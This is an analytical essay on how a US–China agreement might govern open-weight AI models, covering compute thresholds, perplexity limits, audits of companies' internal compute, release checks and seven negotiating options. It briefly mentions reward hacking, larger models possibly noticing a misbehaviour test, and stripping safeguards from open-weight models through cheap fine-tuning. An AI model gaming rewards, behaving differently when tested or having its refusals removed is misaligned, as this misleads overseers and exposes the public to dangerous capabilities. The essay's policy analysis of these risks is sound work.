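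A treaty that copied the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations from California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act could miss some of the most capable models in the world. Both laws use that number to decide which models count as frontier models. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Some of these models had advanced the state of the art. Machine Heart reported that Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the forefront without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one run.

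Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for large developers since June. According to IT Home's *Anthropic Says Most Claude Models This Year Trained on Under 10²⁶ FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying only on the higher threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. David Sacks objected that the lower threshold would burden smaller developers and help richer ones. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he associated leading models with about 10²⁷ operations. Anthropic's disclosure four days later showed that some leading models need less than a tenth of that. A 10²⁵ threshold would still have missed DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B.

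People who work on these agreements disagree about how bad the news is. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called it "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. A commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic had said "most" models, so its strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10²⁶. If dangerous abilities appear only in those, a threshold could still catch those models for a while. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than planners had assumed, so a pause couldn't last as long. These replies are compatible, because the threshold can still work today and become useless within a few years.

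Kaplan also said that computing power may still be the most important resource for AI research, because companies use so much of it for experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. A limit on a company's total computing might therefore stay effective for longer than a limit on any single training run. The limit would work less well against a secret project that copied published methods, since that project could skip many of the experiments.

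A company could also get round a threshold by downloading an open-weight Chinese model and improving it, which would take far fewer operations than training one from scratch. To close this gap, inspectors would have to also count the operations used to train the original model. They would still miss most attempts to remove safeguards. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 300 million tokens takes about 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations, less than 2% of the amount at which monitoring would begin under the draft treaty.

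### Perplexity as a yardstick

Because operation counts are a poor guide to ability, Pachocki of OpenAI proposed measuring the model itself by its perplexity. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a text. Its *loss* is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, and a lower perplexity means better predictions. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in four would have a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4.

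Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would cross each limit only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss has the advantage that developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, when some dangerous abilities may not yet have appeared. Loss also reflects gains from better algorithms, which a count of operations does not capture. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who wasn't sure that perplexity was exactly the right measure but thought it "directionally much better than just compute".

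Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. The first problem is that loss does not reflect what a model learns through reinforcement learning. Machine Heart's figures for several OpenAI models illustrate this. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, 0.904 in OpenAI's units, but o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general ability and GPT-4o scored 127. GPT-4.5 had a lower, and so better, loss than o3 (0.876 compared with 0.902) but a lower ability score (137 compared with 149). A limit set between those two losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more able model.

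Developers could also easily make the loss look worse, for example by changing how they finish pretraining, because customers don't pay for a good loss. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could be highly capable. Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning on smaller models. That might be less safe, because a flaw in how a task rewards the model can teach it to chase high scores. In Anthropic's misbehaviour check, where lower scores are better, its models improved with size, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This evidence is preliminary, since the larger model may just have been better at noticing the test.

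Anthropic and OpenAI both have a commercial interest in which yardstick is chosen, but Ivanov's results from open-weight models partly support Kaplan. Among models with the same perplexity, newer ones scored higher, improving at 52% of the rate of the best open-weight models overall (plausible range 35% to 75%). If the same held for closed models, a cap on perplexity would at best roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure the result would carry over, especially if a cap led companies to put everything into later training. Halving the speed of progress might still be useful in a pacing agreement.

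Perplexity would be easier to verify for open-weight models than for closed ones. O'Shei (2026) objects in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* that the figure depends on the test text and on how a model divides text into tokens. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that outsiders can't compare OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss levels because each company uses its own data and units. Ivanov avoided both problems by running every model on the same recent texts and adjusting for differences in how they divide text into tokens. But that worked only because the developers had published the *base model*, the version before reinforcement learning. A developer could hide its base model's perplexity by publishing only the finished model.

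### Inside the companies

A pacing agreement would also have to cover how companies use unreleased models, above all to build better ones. Inspectors can't detect this use by examining published weights. On Anthropic's ability index, Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, scored 179.4, while an unreleased model from November scored 186.3. Outsiders know about the unreleased model only because Anthropic chose to disclose it.

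*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how an auditor could check a company's internal use of computing. The company would log every job on its chips, including who started it, how long it ran and what code it used. Software and staff would then sort the jobs into research that makes models more capable and everything else, such as serving customers. Every two weeks or so, the company would publish the totals for an outside auditor to check. In one illustration, pacing cuts capability research from 66% of a company's computing to 20%.

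A company could evade this by doing the work on computers it doesn't declare, or by labelling capability research as something else. Dean and Larsen think the basic scheme is too weak to verify a slowdown, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all computing, a company with an allowance of 20% could be using 26%, almost a third more than it should. That error would be tolerable if the limit were meant to slow research by half, but not if it were meant to slow it by a tenth. The same logs could show whether a company had waited the agreed time before using a new model in its research.

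Auditors need access to see any of this. Amodei's plan would give it to *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who could test unreleased models and see how staff use them. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to the idea, and Amodei now wants it in American law. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that evaluators from several organisations check how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides up its computing power.

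Evaluators could reassure the American public about Anthropic without reassuring Beijing. Chinese officials would have to trust people whom an American company had let in and who might not be free to tell a foreign government what they saw. If Beijing sent its own evaluators, they could learn the methods that Washington most wants to keep from China. Chinese developers, who publish their weights but not everything about how they made them, would have the same worry about American evaluators. Each country could use its own evaluators and share only their findings, but then the other country would be relying on their honesty.

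### Release and circulation

Release is the easiest stage to check. If officials test a model beforehand, they can record its *hash*, a short code calculated from the model file that changes if anyone alters it. After release, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the published model is the one officials tested. The developer of a closed model could change it after the test, and outsiders might not notice.

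A company could try to evade a release rule by publishing through a subsidiary or an anonymous account. Investigators might recognise the model from its design and answers, but proving who leaked it would be harder, and by then people would have copies.

Nobody can reliably count the copies of an open-weight model after its release. Hugging Face can report downloads and remove files, and governments can ask cloud companies which models they host. But Loke and Casper note that open-weight models also spread through channels that are often impossible to monitor. China blocks Hugging Face, yet Chinese companies' models account for 41% of the platform's downloads. The parties to an agreement could realistically verify that a company had stopped publishing new models, but not that people had stopped using or modifying the old ones.

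### The reward for secrecy

A rule that applied only to published models would be the easiest kind to verify, which might make it attractive to negotiators, but it would also encourage companies to stop publishing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new model is worth 5 to a Chinese company if it publishes the weights and 3 if it keeps them secret. A compulsory test reduces the model's value to the company by 3, including the effects of delay and the risk of failing. If only published models need the test, publishing is worth 2 and keeping the weights secret is still worth 3, so the company keeps them secret.

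The company could still sell access to the model, use it for research or give it to the army. But American testers would lose their best source of information. They might be able to test the model through the company's service, but Moonshot's restrictions on its service limited what testers could do with Kimi K3 before its release. If the company kept the model in-house, the testers might not know it existed. Washington could then see fewer dangerous releases and conclude that the rule was working, while Chinese developers continued to advance.

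If the test covers every sufficiently capable model, the company pays for it either way. Publishing is then worth 2 and secrecy nothing, so the company publishes. But officials have to find secret models in order to test them. If they find a share *q* of them, secrecy is worth 3 − 3*q* on average, and the company prefers to publish when

2 > 3 − 3*q*

or when *q* is more than one third. In this example, inspectors don't need to find every secret model to remove the reward for secrecy. They would find none from published weights, though, so even a modest rate would require chip monitoring, company logs or evaluators. China's own regulators could do this inside Chinese companies more easily than foreigners could, but Washington would then have to believe what they reported.

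## Terms for handling open-weight models in the talks

The seven main suggestions range from comparing test methods to trading American chips for fewer Chinese open-weight releases. Some would need no inspectors because neither government would promise anything, while others would depend on inspections inside companies. Nearly all the suggestions come from people who work for American institutions, so Chinese officials may be wary of the whole list.

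### Exchanging technical practice

Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for Brookings in July 2026, would keep policy on open models off the agenda. Government experts would meet regularly to compare how they test whether models help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or make errors that could damage critical infrastructure. They could also discuss how to make open models more secure. Washington wouldn't ask China to publish fewer open models, so open-weight developers would lose nothing, and neither side would owe the other anything for what it learned.

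MacCarthy and Schonander expect Beijing to see any pressure over open releases as a disguised attempt to hold back its industry. They use the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as a precedent. Biden and Xi negotiated when and how to announce that humans would keep control of the weapons, but neither made the policy itself depend on the other's consent.

Comparing test methods could give away secrets. According to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), talks on less technical subjects, such as where to draw red lines or how to run a safety institute, would at least avoid leaking the most sensitive details. But red lines are among the hardest subjects politically, and Brookings would leave them until the two sides trust each other more. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, suggests that the two sides could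 instead compare how they organise *red teams*, groups that deliberately try to make a model misbehave, without revealing the prompts they use to extract sensitive data.

Even an exchange that leaked nothing might have no effect, because a Chinese laboratory could learn a better test, discover that its model was dangerous and publish it anyway. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* raises the opposite worry, that talks can gradually lead to binding limits that hurt whichever country honours them. Keeping release policy off the agenda makes such limits on open models less likely.

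### Parallel national measures

Brookings borrowed the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) wants each government to make its own country's AI safer for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does. Beijing might require tests before open releases while Washington required something different of closed models, and neither would break a promise by doing less than the other.

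The talks would help each side learn from the other. Sheehan would share a technique even with an adversary if it made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. American officials could learn from China's four years of registering and testing AI services. Sheehan also thinks that repeated conversations show whether people have thought hard about a risk, which helps predict what they will do. That would not require believing a Chinese official who claimed to take a danger seriously.

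The burden on a Chinese developer would depend on Beijing. The export rules that the ministries drafted in October would still let companies publish a model almost as soon as they reported it, so the burden is small at present.

A government acting alone may ignore harm to other countries. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations told The Wire China that Beijing, for example, might restrict a model like Mythos at home but let companies publish it abroad, because attacks on Western networks might suit it. Criminals could use the same weights against Chinese networks, but Beijing might think those networks were better protected. Sheehan admits that parallel measures may not be enough, and treats a binding agreement as a bonus.

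### Mandatory testing in every country

In his July statement, published by Anthropic, Amodei proposed testing all sufficiently capable models before release for cyber, biological and alignment risks, where alignment means whether a model does what its developers and users intend. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Amodei thinks China might take part because biological weapons threaten it too. The tests would show whether open models are more dangerous than closed ones.

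Each government would have to make the tests compulsory, and Washington would have to end its reported exemption for open-weight models. China may have less to build because it already reviews AI services for content, and MacCarthy thinks it could easily adapt that system to cover safety. Singer reports that Shanghai AI Lab has run tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the results similar to his company's.

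The same test would burden an open-weight developer more, because a developer whose closed model failed could still fix the service around it. Anthropic did something like this with Fable 5, a version of Mythos that blocks sensitive cyber and biology requests. An open-weight model would have to pass the test with its safeguards removed. MacCarthy describes how Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese model whose safeguards had been removed how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and got an answer.

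Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for when developers should release advanced models openly. In *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026), Loke and Casper suggest building one gradually. A joint working group would first share concerns and methods, then draft standards for high-risk open-weight models, and perhaps later agree on red lines for closed models as well.

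Beijing might also distrust Amodei because his statement calls for an end to sales of powerful chips to China. But Huang Li, a Chinese scholar, has proposed something stricter than a test. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that Huang wants the government to bar developers from publishing the weights of any model that could help make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. Chinese officials could adopt a rule like Huang's without appearing to accept Amodei's proposal.

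### Certification by hosts

*How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes enforcing safety tests through the companies that distribute models. A neutral body would write standards for cyber risks, biological weapons and loss of control, and approved auditors would test models against them. American cloud companies, GitHub and Hugging Face could then host a foreign open model only if the model had a certificate. China could set up a similar system or rely on the American one.

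The two articles are only partly consistent. Washington could require certificates under its own law without raising open models in the talks. But in August MacCarthy described access to the American market as leverage over China, which is close to the bargaining he and Schonander had ruled out.

Developers would have to pay for the audit, and those that failed would lose their American hosts. That would also hurt American companies that use Chinese models, which MacCarthy says include Airbnb, DoorDash and the legal software firm Harvey. The hosts would have the hardest job, since Cheung and Wang count more than 100,000 modified versions of Qwen on Hugging Face alone. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, the platform also holds thousands of versions of advanced models with every safeguard deliberately removed.

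Auditors couldn't separately test every modified version of an open-weight model. They could test the original with its safeguards removed and let the certificate cover versions derived from it. That would address the risk from people who only remove refusals, but not from those who train the model in new and dangerous skills.

Some hosts would probably resist. Microsoft and Hugging Face signed the July letter against "premature restrictions", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open weights letter*. The government might also need a new law. A rule issued in January 2025 would have controlled exports of advanced closed weights but exempted published ones, and the Trump administration withdrew it before it took effect.

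MacCarthy replies that without certificates, each side would probably ban the other's models. China has told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, and several American agencies forbid Chinese ones. A certificate would give Chinese developers a way to stay in the American market. This argument is most persuasive while a ban looks likely, but the White House backed away from a general ban in the summer. Beijing would also have good reason to call the scheme a trade barrier if only foreign models needed certificates. In August MacCarthy wanted American models to go through the same review, which largely answers that complaint.

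### Joint research on safeguards that last

*U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) suggests research into "kill switches" for open models and digital fingerprints that would show which model an attacker had used. MacCarthy and Schonander also favour cooperation on open-model security. Governments could fund joint projects on data filtering and removable modules, and researchers in both countries could work on the same published weights without requesting access.

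The research would cost developers little until it produced a working method. Using that method might also cost little, since data filtering added almost nothing to the cost of training in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments.

Kill switches would be harder to agree on than fingerprints. Cheung and Wang explain that Beijing values open weights partly because government offices, banks and the army can run them offline, where no foreign provider can cut them off. Foreign governments that use Chinese models presumably value this protection too, and a switch controlled from abroad would remove it. Fingerprints would not let anyone shut a model down, though an attacker might be able to strip them out.

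In Mallaby's podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*, Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear arms control before turning to AI, described a Cold War precedent in which the United States cooperated with Moscow on *permissive action links*. These locks stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. Both countries wanted to stop thieves and rogue officers from using a stolen bomb, and a lock didn't make the bomb more powerful. But anyone who downloads a model can spend months trying to break its safeguards, while governments keep their bombs under guard.

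The research could therefore fail or succeed too late, but it would still be worth doing alongside any of the other terms. It would help mandatory testing most, because a lasting safeguard would give a developer whose model failed the tests a way to fix the model and publish it.

### Limits on both countries' capabilities

McGuire led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council. Brookings criticises him for treating the dialogue as an arms-control negotiation, but he doesn't expect limits soon. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he argues that Beijing won't accept real constraints while it thinks it can catch up, and that nobody could verify an agreement made now.

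He would begin with a dialogue confined to safety and a campaign of "maximum pressure", in which Washington would close the loopholes that let Chinese companies buy, smuggle or rent American chips. He estimates that this would extend the American lead from eight months to between 18 and 24. Beijing would then fear American AI enough to accept limits of its own in return for even "modest constraints" on American AI. China would keep its word because the United States could use its better models to help detect cheating.

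Chinese open-weight developers would first lose chips and later face a limit on what they could build. American developers would accept milder limits, and Nvidia would lose sales.

Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* reports that some experts expect tighter controls to antagonise China and endanger the talks. Others disagree about the effect of a wide U.S. lead. China Books Review's *Before parity* argues from nuclear history that serious talks on control must wait until China has comparable AI.

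The history of nuclear diplomacy doesn't settle the question. The Baruch Plan failed while the United States had a monopoly on the bomb. The two superpowers agreed on a hotline and a partial test ban in 1963, when the United States still had far more warheads but the Soviet Union could already destroy American cities. McGuire himself gives much of the credit for the 1963 agreements to the Cuban missile crisis the year before, which frightened both governments.

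He answers his critics by saying that the alternatives are to help China catch up and hope it behaves, or to wait for a disaster. But his plan has no rule on open releases in the meantime. Tighter chip controls might make the models that Chinese companies publish less capable, but they would also give those companies another reason to let customers run the models on their own machines.

### Chips for restraint

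Mallaby supported the chip controls in 2023 but had come to doubt them by 2026, partly because of an eight-day visit to China during which people brought up AI safety before he did. He still wouldn't drop the controls unilaterally, but told The Wire China that loosening them "would be a trade worth considering" in return for an agreement against spreading dangerous AI. Under the agreement, both governments would review models before release, much as regulators approve medicines, and the most powerful models would no longer be released with open weights.

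With more chips, Chinese companies could serve more customers themselves, which would make up for some of the business they lost. The chips would help less in the United States, where Li Zixuan of Z.ai said a Chinese company has to be open to enter the market because "people just don't accept your API", meaning its online service. Chips also wouldn't restore Beijing's standing with countries to which it has promised open technology.

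Brookings, Sheehan, Singer and McGuire all reject trading chips for Chinese concessions on AI. Sheehan thinks safety takes sustained effort, which a government wouldn't make if it had agreed only to get chips. That is a good objection to trading chips for better safety research, but a weaker one to trading them for fewer model releases, because outsiders can see whether a company has published a model. McGuire objects that the chips would help China catch up, after which Washington could only hope that China complied.

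In the earlier example with invented numbers, China gains 2 in safety by limiting releases but loses 3 in other ways. Chips worth 2 would leave it 1 better off, so it would accept. Suppose the United States gains 4 from China's restraint. If it loses 3 in advantage by sending the chips, it still gains 1 overall and both countries sign, but if it loses 5, it refuses.

Mallaby would give a low estimate of that cost, since China is only about six months behind despite the controls. McGuire would give a high one, because he expects the controls to hurt China more as models need more computing power.

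Beijing may not value the chips enough. *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (Khalid, 2026) reports that after Trump allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 in December 2025, Beijing told customs officers to block the chips and companies to hold their orders. *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (MLex, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi didn't discuss chip controls in May, partly because relief from them had become less urgent for Beijing.

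Xi reportedly asked for looser export controls in September. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told investors in May that China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States. Chinese companies probably want American chips more than their government does, because the government also wants to build up domestic chipmakers. Washington might have to offer something better than the H200, which would be a bigger concession.

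### A model that finds flaws as well as Mythos

Suppose a Chinese laboratory is two weeks from publishing a model that finds software flaws as well as Mythos 5, the Anthropic model that Washington restricted in June 2026. Nobody had published such a model by October. Measurements that year put Chinese models five to seven months behind American ones in cyber capability, so a Chinese match for Mythos 5 would be due between November 2026 and January 2027.

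The test would have to measure whether a model can exploit flaws, meaning turn them into working attacks, as well as whether it can find them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* separates these two skills. Defenders need to find flaws to fix them, so a model that could only find them might reasonably pass. Suppose the model being tested, with its refusals trained away, also builds working attacks as well as Mythos 5 does. It would then fail.

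Under a technical exchange, nobody would have to run the test or act on the result. American experts could explain why Anthropic held back its first Mythos model. It gave the model only to selected companies and open-source developers, through Project Glasswing, so they could fix important systems before similar models spread. By July the project covered 150 organisations in 15 countries, but none in China, and Amodei had refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

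Chinese companies benefit when Glasswing members fix software that the whole world uses, but nobody has used Mythos to check purely Chinese systems. Those systems could be among the most exposed to the new model, which may be the best argument for delay an American expert could offer. If Beijing wasn't convinced, the laboratory could publish the model on schedule. Washington could then only warn companies and help them install fixes.

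Under worldwide testing, a Chinese testing body would examine the model before publication, and the model's failure would stop its release. The laboratory could still sell a monitored service, supply the model to vetted security firms or publish a weaker version. Filtering out the dangerous skills would also make the model worse at programming.

A fixed delay might be more acceptable than an indefinite ban. *Before parity* proposes a "defensive catch-up period" whenever a new model crosses a defined threshold above the state of the art, with China promising the same restraint if one of its models moved ahead. The laboratory's model would only match an American one, so it wouldn't trigger the delay unless the rule also covered the first *open* model at that level. A 90-day delay would be a considerable setback for a developer. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the best closed models when its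 weights came out. Waiting another 90 days would have put it 154 days behind, only slightly better than Amazon's Ergo at 175.

The laboratory could fairly complain that Anthropic's Mythos would fail the same test, yet Anthropic could keep selling the safeguarded Fable 5. Washington would worry that the Chinese testers might pass a dangerous model. American testers could repeat the test after publication, but that would be too late to prevent the release. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before its weights came out, so a joint check is possible, though their findings didn't bind Moonshot.

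Under a chips-for-restraint deal, a Chinese laboratory would keep its model's weights private, and Washington would license an agreed number of chips. The laboratory could use the chips to serve more customers itself. It could also use them to train a model that is even better at carrying out attacks, unless the deal limited that too.

A separate payment for each withheld model would reward Chinese companies for building dangerous ones. A standing rule on withholding models, with chips delivered in instalments, would avoid that incentive. If a laboratory published a model anyway, Washington could cancel the next delivery, but it couldn't recover the published weights or the chips it had already sent. If Beijing had already decided to block the model's release for its own safety, Washington would have sent chips without gaining anything in return.

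### How the terms compare

The ratings in this table are rough judgements, and they assume that both governments carry out what they agree.

| Term | Risk reduced | Cost to the US | Cost to China | Ease of checking | Likely to look like containment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical exchange | Small | Possible leaks | Possible leaks | Nothing to check | Unlikely |
| Parallel measures | Depends on each government | Chosen at home | Chosen at home | Easy for published models, hard for secret ones | Unlikely |
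| Worldwide testing | Large if failure stops a release | New law, some delays | Delays, and failed models stay unpublished | Easy for published models, hard for secret ones | Likely if tied to chip controls |
| Host certification | Moderate | Work for hosts, fewer models for users | Loss of American hosts for failed models | Easy on large platforms, hard elsewhere | Very likely if only foreign models need it |
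| Joint research | None at first, perhaps large later | Small | Small | Easy, since both sides can test the methods | Unlikely |
| Capability limits | Potentially the largest, but not soon | Modest limits, lost chip sales | Fewer chips, then stricter limits | Very hard | Almost certain |
| Chips for restraint | Moderate to large | A smaller lead | Lost users and prestige, partly offset by chips | Easy for releases, hard for the use of chips | Possible, though China is paid |

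The terms Beijing could accept most easily would do little at first to keep a dangerous model off the internet. Worldwide testing would do much more, and negotiators could make it easier to accept by starting with biological weapons. Both countries are vulnerable to a pandemic, and Amodei and Huang both call these weapons a danger. Developers can also filter out virology more easily than hacking. But a biology test alone wouldn't have stopped the laboratory's flaw-finding model.

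Washington could pursue several of these terms at once, but not both McGuire's and Mallaby's, because McGuire's requires tighter chip controls and Mallaby's might require looser ones. In November 2026 the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, which moved American policy closer to McGuire's proposal.
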